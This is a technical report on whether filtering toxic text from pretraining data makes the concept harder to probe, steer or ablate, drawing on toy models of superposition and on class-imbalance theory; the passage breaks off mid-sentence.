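# How training-data frequency affects whether a concept can be separated and steered inside a neural network

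## The argument that filtering training data weakens control

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, it learns to do this from billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Pretraining data filtering means removing certain kinds of text from this data. Developers do this partly for safety, because a model trained on less abusive text should write less of it. Some researchers object that a model trained on filtered data still learns the unwanted concept, but less well, which makes it harder for developers to detect and suppress.

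The usual test case is toxicity, which *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) defines as text that is profane, explicit, insulting or threatening. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), toxicity filters use blocked web addresses, blocked words, or classifiers that score each document. The original version of C4, a widely used web corpus, left out every document that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, scores text from 0 to 1, and developers remove documents that score above a threshold they choose. Developers still filter training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing "not safe for work" material and personal data before training, with filters for individual harms to follow.

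### Directions, and the tools that use them

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer reads from and adds to a running list for each token, called the residual stream. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models in which this list has 1,024 entries, so each token's activations are a point in a 1,024-dimensional space.

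The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) popularized the idea in its present form. It describes the activation vector as a sum, $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. The activation vector for a rude sentence in French would be some amount of the toxicity direction plus some amount of the French direction.

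Networks don't represent every concept as a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some that way. Days of the week count against the strong version because some models represent them on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute but guarantees little, since a direction for one concept in one model is no evidence of a direction for another concept or in another model. The evidence for toxicity is fairly good, because the survey lists detoxification among the changes that experimenters have produced by moving activations along a direction.

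A space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 mutually perpendicular directions, and text has far more properties than that. Elhage and colleagues use the word superposition for the way their small networks represent more features than there are dimensions, by letting the directions overlap. The overlaps can be small because a high-dimensional space has room for many directions that are almost perpendicular, but they still cause features to interfere with each other. Suppose that toxicity and sports commentary have directions of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.3. If sports commentary is active at strength 2 in a polite match report, the reading for toxicity will be 0.6. Sparsity keeps this interference manageable. If each feature is inactive on most inputs, two overlapping features are seldom active together, and the network's nonlinear steps can cut small false signals to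 zero.

Three tools for controlling a model use directions in its activations. A probe is a linear classifier trained on activations from texts labelled toxic or harmless; if it separates the two groups well, the concept is separable. Steering changes the activations by adding a vector while the model runs, so subtracting a multiple of the toxicity direction should make the output less toxic. Ablation removes the component of the activations along that direction. For an activation vector $h$ and a unit toxicity direction $v$, it replaces $h$ with $h - (h \cdot v)v$, so the component along $v$ is zero for any input.

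A direction that detects a concept well is not necessarily the best one for changing it. Lee and colleagues describe a theoretical result that unifies detection and steering when angles are measured in a suitable way. But the proof covers only a network's last layer, and steering against toxicity tends to work best in the middle layers.

### The four links

The case against filtering runs as follows.

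1. A concept that is rarer in the training data gets less representational capacity.
2. With less capacity, its direction overlaps more with the directions of other concepts.
3. Overlap makes probes less accurate and makes steering and ablation disturb other abilities.
4. Filters are imperfect, so the filtered concept ends up rare, not absent.

If all four hold, filtering can cost a developer control over the very behaviour that it was supposed to reduce.

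The claim about capacity rests on the fact that training lowers prediction error. A concept that seldom occurs accounts for little of that error, so keeping a separate direction for it lowers the error only slightly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the capacity of feature $i$ as $C_i = \|w_i\|^4 / \sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$, where $w_i$ is the feature's direction and the sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. Capacity is 1 when no other feature overlaps with feature $i$. For directions of length one, it is 1 divided by one plus the sum of the squared overlaps with other features. Low capacity and high overlap are then the same thing, so the first two links in the argument reduce to the single empirical claim that rarity causes overlap. Li and colleagues use a simpler measure, entanglement, which is a feature's largest overlap with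 any other single feature. Outside toy models, researchers can't compute either measure exactly, because nobody has a full list of the features in a trained language model.

The match report shows why overlap should hurt the tools. Its reading of 0.6 could lead a toxicity probe to flag it wrongly, and a developer who pushes activations away from toxicity also pushes them some way along the sports direction. More generally, Li and colleagues say that an edit along one direction has unwanted side effects on every feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it.

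The best documented of the four claims is that filters miss some of the text they are meant to remove. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier work that found significant amounts of hate speech and sexually explicit text in C4 even after filtering. Classifiers make mistakes, and web text comes in many languages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that whether a passage is harmful depends on its context. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that two other methods of removing knowledge outperform filtering when the labels contain errors. A stricter filter misses less but also removes good text. Blocking pornography, for example, has also reduced the amount of LGBTQ+ and African American English text.

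Suppose one per cent of a trillion-token corpus is toxic, and a filter removes 95 per cent of the toxic text. Half a billion toxic tokens remain, about 0.05 per cent of the filtered corpus. Toxic text is then rare, but reading it all would still take roughly ten years of full-time work.

### Where the argument comes from

The observation behind this argument predates its framing in terms of directions. Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently curated data. To filter for toxicity, they scored documents with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also built an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents. They then measured how often each model produced toxic text and, after finetuning (further training on a specific task), how well it identified toxic text on three datasets.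 The most heavily filtered models produced toxic text least often but were the worst at identifying it. The inverse filter gave the best identification results on all three datasets.

Heavy filtering also shrinks the corpus (the 0.3 threshold kept 61 per cent of C4), which might by itself explain worse identification. Corpus size is probably not the full explanation, though, because a filter for text quality improved identification despite removing more than half the data. The differences can also be small. In a companion experiment that dropped whole sources from the training mix, removing the Common Crawl web scrape hurt identification most, but the score on the Toxigen dataset fell only from 90.8 to 90.0. Every model had by then been finetuned on labelled examples of toxicity, which may have narrowed the gap. Longpre and colleagues advised developers to favour identification during pretraining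 and to curb toxic output afterwards, with methods such as instruction tuning. They tested what the models could recognise after finetuning and did not examine how the models represent toxicity internally.

Li and colleagues used a toy experiment to develop a hypothesis about how filtering weakens control. They treated pretraining and later training as one system, and drew on earlier work showing that alignment methods bypass the machinery for toxic text without removing it. They reasoned that a corpus like C4 has so little toxic text that the model's representation of toxicity may overlap with those of unrelated, more common concepts. Aggressive steering against toxicity would then damage general ability. When they tested the hypothesis by adding toxic forum text to the training data of larger models, steering worked better, up to a point.

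Another group had a similar concern. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful documents to explain their dangers while keeping the information in them. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) gives the purpose of such rewriting as "conceptual coverage", meaning that the model should know about the topic without learning to act on it.

### The case for filtering

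A model that never learned a behaviour doesn't need to be steered away from it. Steering, ablation and refusal training leave the model's abilities in place, and anyone who holds the weights can switch these safeguards off or train them away. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology text with possible weapons uses out of the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The resulting ignorance withstood far more hostile retraining than safeguards added after training did. On this view, it doesn't matter if a probe for an absent ability works poorly, because the model has no such ability to detect.

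Filtering can also reduce toxicity directly. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that models trained on filtered C4 were less toxic, and that stronger filters tended to lower toxicity further. Li and colleagues also found that toxic training text made their models more toxic before any intervention. The benefit they claim therefore depends on developers applying the intervention and users being unable to remove it. Neither is assured when a model's weights are openly released.

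Keeping a model ignorant of a concept is a limited safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance from a search tool. A model that moderates comments has to recognise abuse in what others write, even if its own output is mild. A good internal representation of the concept would be useful in both cases.

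O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the findings, which they call speculative. Their explanation is that propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, do not require precise knowledge, and a model may have to represent them to resist them. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, so a filter can keep it out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the evidence so far similarly suggests that filtering works better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

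### Well represented, crowded or not learned

Much of the disagreement is about how well a model represents a concept after filtering. The concept may be well represented, with a direction that overlaps little with others. The model may be able to use the concept even though its direction has a good deal of interference. Or the model may not have learned the concept at all. Elhage and colleagues saw a stricter version of this division in their toy networks, where a feature had its own dimension, shared one in superposition, or was not represented, with what looked like sharp transitions between the cases. In a large language model, almost every concept probably shares dimensions with others, so "well represented" has to mean low overlap, which is a matter of degree.

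The argument against filtering applies if the model still learns the concept but its representation overlaps with those of other concepts, while the argument for filtering is strongest where the model has not learned the concept. Both could be right, and then partial filtering would be the worst choice, because the model would keep the behaviour and the developer would lose some control over it.

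A failed probe does not establish which state a concept is in. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, which suggested that the network had no linear representation of the board. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" then reached 99 per cent in a middle layer, which showed that the researchers had first probed for the wrong concept. A successful probe is also limited evidence, because it can find information that the network never uses.

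### Four meanings of "frequency"

Researchers measure how common a concept is in several ways, including its *count*, the number of times it occurs in the training data, and its *share*, the fraction of training tokens that concern it. A concept can be common by one measure and rare by another. In the invented corpus above, toxicity has a tiny share after filtering but still has an enormous count.

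*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can see a fact many times and still fail to learn it if such facts make up too small a share of the training data. The researchers mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall the facts. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the mix, a model with 70 million parameters saw each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. In shorter runs, accuracy began to climb steadily only when the share exceeded roughly 30 per cent. Their explanation is that a model with limited capacity uses it where it reduces overall error most, so the model can learn nothing from a small slice of the data however long training lasts. Larger models need a smaller share. These thresholds concern the recall of hundreds of thousands of separate facts and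 should not be applied to toxicity, which is one broad property.

A *co-occurrence count* is the number of times two things, such as a country and its capital, appear together. It suits questions about facts that link two terms. The *probability of being active* is the chance that a feature is present on a given input, and sparsity is one minus that probability. Researchers can only estimate this probability for web text, but Elhage and colleagues could set it exactly because they generated the data for their toy networks.

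## How a small network divides its dimensions between common and rare features

The claim that rarity causes overlap comes from toy models, which are networks small enough for a researcher to inspect every feature's direction. Most later work uses the model that Elhage and colleagues trained on generated lists of numbers, in which each number stood for one feature. In this model, a feature's frequency is the probability that it is active on a given input.

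### The model

An input $x$ has $n$ entries, one for each feature. Entry $x_i$ is zero with probability $S_i$, the feature's sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with $W_i$, adds a bias $b_i$, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to lower the loss

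$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x_i')^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, meaning how much an error in that feature counts. Importance and frequency are separate settings. In text, a negation changes what comes next a great deal whenever it occurs, and a stray double space hardly changes it at all, however often either one appears.

Without the ReLU, the loss reduces to something close to

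$$\sum_i I_i (1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j (W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

Elhage and colleagues call the first sum feature benefit, because it shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. They call the second interference, and it grows whenever two directions are not perpendicular. In this linear network, the benefit of an extra feature never outweighs its interference, so the network represents the $m$ most important features, each in its own dimension, and does not represent the rest.

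The ReLU changes this by removing negative readings. When two features point in opposite directions and only one is active, it produces a negative reading for the other, which the ReLU correctly sets to zero. Errors arise only when both are active at once, which is rare for sparse features. With five features of varying importance in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that a network trained on dense data kept only the two most important. One trained at 80 per cent sparsity kept four, as two opposite pairs, and one trained at 90 per cent kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

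### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows the trade-off exactly. Suppose two equally important features are active independently, with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. The calculation below is original to this report, though *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) gives a more general formula that leads to the same losses.

Suppose the network gives the only dimension to feature 1 and drops feature 2. Feature 1 comes back perfectly. For feature 2 the best the network can do is to output its average, $p_2/2$, every time, and the expected squared error is then the variance of $x_2$:

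$$\frac{p_2}{3} - \frac{p_2^2}{4}$$

Suppose instead that it stores the two as opposites, $W = [1, -1]$, with no bias. The readings are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only one feature is active, both readings are right. If both are active, the larger one comes back too small by the value of the smaller one, and the smaller one comes back as zero, so the squared error is twice the square of the smaller value. For two random values between 0 and 1 that averages $1/3$, and both features are active with probability $p_1 p_2$. The expected cost is

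$$\frac{p_1 p_2}{3}$$

| $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Cost of dropping feature 2 | Cost of storing the two as opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0160 | 0.0008 |
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.00017 | 0.000008 |
| 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.0160 | 0.0163 |

When each feature is active on one input in twenty, sharing the dimension gives about one-nineteenth of the loss from dropping feature 2. Making feature 2 a hundred times rarer barely changes that ratio, because the loss that storing it removes and the loss that storing it adds both scale with $p_2$. Sharing gives the lower loss whenever $p_1 < 1 - \tfrac{3}{4}p_2$. Rarity alone therefore doesn't make a feature not worth storing; the feature sharing its dimension must also be active almost all the time, as in the last row.

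However, when a rare feature shares a dimension with a common one, the rare feature's reading is less reliable, even though the geometry is symmetrical. In the second row of the table, feature 1 is active one in twenty times that feature 2 is active, and it then spoils the reading of feature 2. Feature 2 spoils the reading of feature 1 only one in 2,000 times that feature 1 is active.

These formulas compare only fixed arrangements. They don't show how quickly training would find the better one, and the absolute gain from storing a very rare feature is tiny.

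Shi and colleagues analyze a simpler version in which an active feature always has the value 1. If both features have frequency $p$, dropping one and always predicting zero for it gives an expected loss of $p$. Storing the two as opposites in a shared dimension gives an expected loss of $2p^2$, which is lower when $p$ is below one half.

### The phase diagram and its corrections

For this two-feature problem, Elhage and colleagues fixed the importance of one feature at 1, varied the importance of an "extra" feature from 0.1 to 10, and varied the sparsity of both together. They trained ten networks at each combination of settings and recorded whether the extra feature was absent, shared the dimension or had it to itself. They plotted the results in what they called a phase diagram, after the charts that show when water is ice, liquid or steam. It has a region for each outcome, with what looked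 like abrupt borders between them.

With importance added, the formulas above give rough thresholds for when two equally frequent features share the dimension. If the features are equally important, they share it when their frequency is below 4/7. If one is a tenth as important as the other, they share it only when their frequency is below about 0.16.

The diagram varies the features' relative importance, which does not have the same effect as varying their relative frequency. At a frequency of 0.05, the network does better to drop feature 2 if errors in it count less than about a thirty-seventh as much as errors in feature 1. When feature 1 is this sparse, there is no corresponding threshold below which feature 2 is too rare to keep. Making feature 2 less important does not reduce the error it causes in reading feature 1 when both are present, whereas making it rarer means they are seldom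 present together. The diagram therefore does not directly show what happens to rare concepts.

In a comment published with the original paper, Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, corrected the map by solving the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases. He found an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had missed, in which both features point the same way with weights near $1/\sqrt{2}$. Each reading is then the average of the two inputs, so the network cannot tell the features apart. This "confused feature" regime, as McGrath called it, occurs when both features are important and neither is sparse, so it matters little for rare concepts. He also showed that one of the borders is gradual, because the best weights shift smoothly as sparsity changes.

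The diagram also depends on the network's activation function, the nonlinear step that ReLU performs here. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the diagram and found that the regions look quite different with other activation functions.

### How much of a dimension a feature gets

With more than two features, "shared" covers many degrees of sharing. Elhage and colleagues measure the degree with a quantity they call dimensionality:

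$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator roughly counts how many features share its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, each member of an opposite pair scores $1/(1+1) = 1/2$, and an ignored feature scores 0. Shi and colleagues point out that capacity and dimensionality are the same quantity, since multiplying top and bottom by $\|W_i\|^2$ gives the capacity formula $C_i$.

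The features' dimensionality scores can't add up to more than $m$. When equally important and equally frequent features share this limited total, they form regular shapes such as triangles (2/3 of a dimension each), pentagons (2/5) and tetrahedra (3/4). *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the scores add up to exactly $m$ in this toy model, the features fall into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces. In the paper's example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle on a plane, while heads and tails lie at opposite ends of a third axis. A feature interferes only with others in its group, so their frequency affects it more than the frequency of features in general.

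An opposite pair works well for reconstruction, but its overlap is 1, the largest possible, because overlap ignores the sign of the cosine similarity. Both features in the pair are therefore as entangled as possible by Li and colleagues' measure. High overlap does not always lead to frequent false readings, at least in a network whose ReLU removes negative readings.

### Why crowding hurts the rare feature

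A space of $m$ dimensions can hold at most $2m$ directions, arranged as $m$ opposite pairs, without any two having positive cosine similarity. A space of 1,024 dimensions could therefore hold 2,048 features, far fewer than text contains. Beyond that number, some features must have directions with positive cosine similarity, and then a single active feature is enough to cause an error.

Elhage and colleagues isolate this effect by splitting the loss according to how many features are active at once. For very sparse data, the inputs with exactly one active feature matter most. They wrote this part of the loss for equally frequent features. If the frequencies differ but are all small, and importance is equal, the share of it that comes from reading a rare feature $r$ is approximately

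$$p_r \int_0^1 \big(x - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_r\|^2 x + b_r)\big)^2 dx \;+\; \sum_{i \neq r} p_i \int_0^1 \mathrm{ReLU}(W_r \cdot W_i\, x + b_r)^2 dx$$

The first term is the error in reading the rare feature $r$ when it is present, multiplied by that feature's own frequency. The second is the error from false readings, when some other feature is active and $r$ is not, multiplied by the neighbours' frequencies. In the opposite pair the false readings were zero, so rarity did no harm there.

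To see the effect in numbers, set the bias to zero and give every direction length one. Storing the rare feature then saves about $p_r/3$. A neighbour with a positive cosine similarity of $c_i$ adds $p_i c_i^2/3$ in false readings. If the other directions stay where they are, storing the feature is worthwhile only if, roughly,

$$p_r > \sum_i p_i c_i^2$$

where the sum runs over the neighbours that lean towards it. In a regular pentagon, each feature has two such neighbours, with a cosine similarity of 0.31. Let every feature have a frequency of 0.05. Storing one of them saves 0.0167 and costs 0.0032 in false readings. Now make that feature ten times rarer. The saving falls to 0.0017 but the false readings still cost 0.0032, because the neighbours are as active as before. Storing the feature now makes the loss worse.

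Training can reduce interference between features by turning the rare feature's direction away from the neighbours that are active most often, if there is room, or by producing a negative bias. The bias sets small false activations to zero, but it also removes faint real ones. Elhage and colleagues found slightly negative biases in their pentagon arrangements of features, with longer vectors to compensate for the lost signal.

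### What happens when one feature becomes rarer

In the most direct test of relative rarity in this model, Elhage and colleagues put five equally important features, each active with probability 0.05, into two dimensions and obtained a regular pentagon. They then made one feature more or less frequent and left the other four unchanged.

As the chosen feature became more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it, giving it more space. They moved closer as it became rarer. The pentagon only stretched until the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, at a frequency of roughly 0.02. Then the best arrangement changed abruptly so that the four common features formed two opposite pairs at right angles, and the network no longer represented the rare one.

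The collapse increases each common feature's share from 2/5 of a dimension in the regular pentagon to 1/2. When only one feature is active, the common features also no longer cause false readings in one another. The simple rule above can't predict the threshold because it leaves out these gains and the effect of the biases.

The threshold describes the arrangement with the lowest loss, which training doesn't always find. Elhage and colleagues report that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, has trouble moving from one arrangement to another, so they had to train each network several times and keep the best result. A single training run could therefore keep a feature that the best arrangement omits, or lose one that it includes.

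### Sparse in general, rare by comparison

Sparsity lets a network store more features when all of them become rarer, but a feature that becomes rarer on its own loses its place. If every feature becomes ten times rarer, the benefit of storing each one falls tenfold, and so do the false readings caused by single neighbours. Errors from two features being active at once fall a hundredfold, so the total error from sharing dimensions falls by more than the benefit. If only one feature becomes ten times rarer, its benefit still falls tenfold, but the false readings caused by its neighbours stay the same.

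Filtering resembles the case of a single rarer feature because it lowers the frequency of one concept and leaves most others nearly unchanged. The filter in the earlier example removed 95 per cent of toxic text, which made toxicity about twenty times rarer relative to everything else. That is well above a factor of 2.5, but the 2.5 figure comes from a case with five equally important features in two dimensions, where a crowded feature has almost no room to move away from the others. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition was likely to carry over to real networks but were much less sure about the geometry.

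### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain more generally why features end up ignored, shared or fully represented. They assume that extra capacity for a feature never raises the loss, and that the network can divide its dimensions in any proportions. When the loss is as low as possible, a small increase in capacity must then lower it by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of these features to another would lower the loss further. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small increase would lower the loss by less than this amount, and a whole dimension if the last small increase still lowers it by more.

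A network benefits from making features share dimensions when each extra fraction of a dimension given to a feature helps less than the one before. If each extra fraction helps more, every feature gets a whole dimension or none. Scherlis and colleagues worked out which case applies in a small network that squares its hidden values and adds them up. They found that features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is a statistic that is high when a quantity is usually near zero and occasionally far from it.

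Sparser features have higher kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability $p$ and then takes a random value in a range centred on zero, its kurtosis is $9/(5p)$. Features can share dimensions once this exceeds 3, which happens when $p$ is below 0.6. Sparser data also lets features share over a wider range of importance. At $p = 0.05$, the most important feature that shares can be 17.5 times as important as the least.

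In their formula, a feature's capacity depends sharply on its importance. If six equally important features share three dimensions and each has a frequency of 0.05, each gets half a dimension. If one is half as important as the others, it gets about a quarter of a dimension and the others rise to 0.55 each. It gets nothing if it is less than about an eleventh as important as the others, and a dimension to itself if it is more than 2.3 times as important.

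The two toy models show the same broad pattern, but the boundaries between its regions differ. In the squaring network, a feature's capacity rises smoothly with its importance. In the ReLU network, it stays near one half over a wide region, because storing two features in opposite directions along one dimension is so efficient. With six features in three dimensions, a feature orders of magnitude more important than any other could still share a dimension in the ReLU network, but never did in the squaring network.

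Scherlis and colleagues gave every feature the same distribution, which limits how far their results apply to rare concepts. They varied how sparse all the features were and how important one was, but never made one feature rarer than the rest. The rule about equal marginal value doesn't depend on features sharing a distribution, so it should still hold for a rare feature, but the formula and the numbers it gives may not.

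### Ten thousand features

Guo and colleagues varied relative frequency in the same ReLU network, but with 10,000 equally important features. They made frequency fall with rank according to a power law. When the network was too narrow to represent all the features, it tended to represent the most frequent ones, and the rarest were the last to gain a direction as width increased.

Among the features that did get a direction, more frequent ones took up more dimensions, as measured by Guo and colleagues' upper bound on dimensionality. The sum of a feature's squared overlaps with all the others is roughly one divided by this measure, so a feature with half the measured dimensionality has about twice the total squared overlap. Rarer features also had longer vectors and more negative biases, so the network filtered their readings more strongly. This is the clearest support in a toy model for the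 claim that rarity causes overlap, and it holds when all features are equally important.

In the setting that Guo and colleagues examine most closely, the most common of the 10,000 features is only about six times as frequent as the rarest. Their calculation of which features get more space is precise only when the differences in frequency are small. They also treat the features as independent, apart from one simple form of correlation, and study the average loss rather than the loss on a finite dataset. A rare feature in their analysis competes with many others but never runs short of examples, whereas a concept filtered from a real corpus might.

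## How imbalance and learning order leave rare concepts with weak or merged directions

In the toy models of the previous section, rare features are at a disadvantage because dimensions are scarce. A network with dimensions to spare can also represent rare concepts badly, because pressure to keep weights small can make it merge several rare classes into one, and because gradient descent learns weak patterns late. A developer can't use a merged direction to tell two rare concepts apart, and a concept learned late may be missing if training stops early. A short direction, along which the activations move only a little, may still be clean enough to use.

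### Rare classes that merge

*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) studied classifiers, which sort each input into one of $K$ classes. The last layer has a weight vector $w_k$ for each class, and the network scores class $k$ by taking the dot product of $w_k$ with the input's activation vector $h$. So $w_k$ is the network's direction for class $k$.

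To make the problem tractable, they kept only this last layer and let the activations for each training example take any value, within a limit on their average size. Their "layer-peeled model" minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\mathcal{L}(Wh_{k,i},\,y_k)$$

subject to

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\|w_k\|^2\le E_W,\qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i\|h_{k,i}\|^2\le E_H$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples in class $k$, $N$ is the total, $y_k$ is the correct label, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The limits $E_W$ and $E_H$ stand in for weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

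If all classes are the same size, the best solution spreads the weight vectors as far apart as possible. With $K$ classes, every pair then has a cosine similarity of $-1/(K-1)$, or about $-0.11$ for ten classes. Fang and colleagues gave some classes $n_A$ examples each and the others a smaller number, $n_B$, and called $R = n_A/n_B$ the imbalance ratio. As $R$ rose, the weight vectors of the minority classes turned towards one another. In their numerical solutions, these vectors became identical once $R$ passed a threshold, an effect they call minority collapse. The network then gave all minority classes equal probability on every input.

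They proved only that, if the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are classes, the differences between the minority vectors shrink to zero as the ratio $R$ goes to infinity. They left open whether the vectors become exactly equal at a finite ratio.

The theorem assumes enough dimensions for every class, so crowding can't be the cause. Suppose there are seven majority and three minority classes, with $R = 1{,}000$, so that 3 in every 7,003 examples belong to a minority class. If a network identifies these examples as minority but gives the three classes equal probability, its loss on each is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, which adds less than 0.0005 to the average loss. Separating the three classes would use part of the limited weight budget, and using that part on the common classes reduces the average loss more.

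Fang and colleagues tested the prediction on two designs of image-recognition network, VGG and ResNet, using pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). The minority vectors merged at high ratios, but sometimes only at extreme ones. With seven majority classes, the vectors in ResNet18 merged only at a ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR10, which left one training image in each minority class, and at 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which left two.

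Such small classes would be hard to learn in any case, so a further experiment tested the effect of imbalance separately from the effect of having few images. It kept five or six images in each minority class and gave the majority classes either the same number or 1,000 times as many. The networks were less accurate on the minority classes in the imbalanced case, even though those classes had no fewer images, and they assigned many of the images to majority classes.

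More training on the same data shouldn't separate the merged vectors, because merging is the best solution under the limits. With weaker weight decay, the vectors merge only at a higher imbalance ratio. Reweighting works better in theory than in practice. In the layer-peeled model, repeating each minority example $R$ times restores equal angles between all classes. In real networks, repetition spread the minority vectors apart, and at a ratio of 1,000 on FashionMNIST it raised VGG11's accuracy on five minority classes from 20 to 57 per cent. ResNet18's accuracy on three minority classes rose only from 5.5 to 8.1 per cent. The best results never came from the full 1,000 repetitions, probably because copies of a few images add little information about new ones.

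A single rare class has no other rare class to merge with, so minority collapse is little help in predicting the effects of a filter that removes one narrow topic. A toxicity filter, however, removes threats, slurs and sexual content together, which makes several concepts rare at once. If the effect carries over to language models, a filtered model might keep a shared direction for all the filtered content but lose the separate directions for each kind. A general toxicity probe could still work, but developers would have no direction for suppressing threats without also affecting sexual content.

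### Rare tokens in next-token prediction

A language model's last layer is also a classifier, with one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each training step moves the correct next token's output vector towards the current activations. It moves every other token's vector away from those activations, in proportion to the probability the model gave that token.

Early in training, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives each token a probability of about 1 in 50,000. Over a million positions, a token that occurs once gets one full-strength pull towards its own context and many small pushes away from other contexts, which are about 20 times as strong in total. Other rare tokens get nearly the same pushes, so their vectors drift in the same direction. Gao and colleagues described this pattern in text-generating models in 2019 and called it representation degeneration. The pushes weaken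 as the model learns to give rare tokens a low probability, but the vectors keep a shared component unless later training removes it.

What happens after very long training is the subject of Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*. They also let the activations for each distinct context vary freely, and they followed the best solution as the penalty on large weights shrank to zero. The matrix of scores for every token in every context then splits into two parts:

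$$L_\lambda \approx L^{\text{in}} + r(\lambda)\,L^{\text{mm}}$$

The first part, $L^{\text{in}}$, records how often each token follows each context. The second separates tokens that sometimes follow a context from tokens that never do. As the penalty $\lambda$ approaches zero, the first part stays finite, but the second part's multiplier $r(\lambda)$ grows without limit. The directions therefore come to depend only on which tokens can follow a context, so two contexts with the same set of possible next tokens end up with the same direction, even if the probabilities of those tokens differ.

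This doesn't contradict minority collapse, because the penalty and the imbalance have opposite effects. Fang and colleagues raised the imbalance until classes merged, with the limits on the weights fixed, while Zhao and colleagues removed the penalty without changing the data.

Their result also allows rarity to matter in one way, because tokens that follow few distinct contexts can have similar output vectors. They approximate the geometry of these vectors with a matrix that has a row for each token and a column for each *distinct* context. If $k$ of the $V$ tokens can follow a context, its column holds $1-k/V$ for those tokens and $-k/V$ for the rest. Suppose there are 100 tokens and 400 contexts, and ten tokens can follow each context. Two tokens that each follow 40 contexts, with none in common, have rows with a cosine similarity of $-0.11$. If each follows only one context, again with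 none in common, the similarity is 0.79, because both rows hold the same value for the 398 contexts that neither token follows.

By this approximation, removing most of the different contexts in which a token occurs can do lasting harm to its direction, but repeating the same text less often does not. A document filter mainly removes contexts. High similarity between two rare tokens may still overstate the problem, since much of what they share only indicates that a token is unlikely in the given context, and a developer could subtract it.

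Zhao and colleagues checked their predictions on very small models. One was a four-layer transformer with 128 dimensions and a vocabulary of 104 tokens, trained on about 400 distinct contexts from simple children's stories until its loss was almost as low as possible. Their theory requires at least as many dimensions as tokens, but most language models have far fewer. The effects concern individual tokens, so they are most relevant to the name of an obscure pathogen or a rare slur, and less so to toxicity in general, which people mostly express in common words.

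### Strong patterns first

Rarity also affects when a network learns something. The basic theory comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which analysed deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Such a network might learn to list an item's properties, such as that a canary can fly. The correlations between items and properties split into *modes*, each of which links a group of items to a group of properties with some strength $s$. A mode that separates animals from plants is strong because it accounts for much of the data, while one that separates birds from fish is weaker.

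Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and the weights start out small. If $u$ is the strength with which a network with one hidden layer currently represents a mode, then

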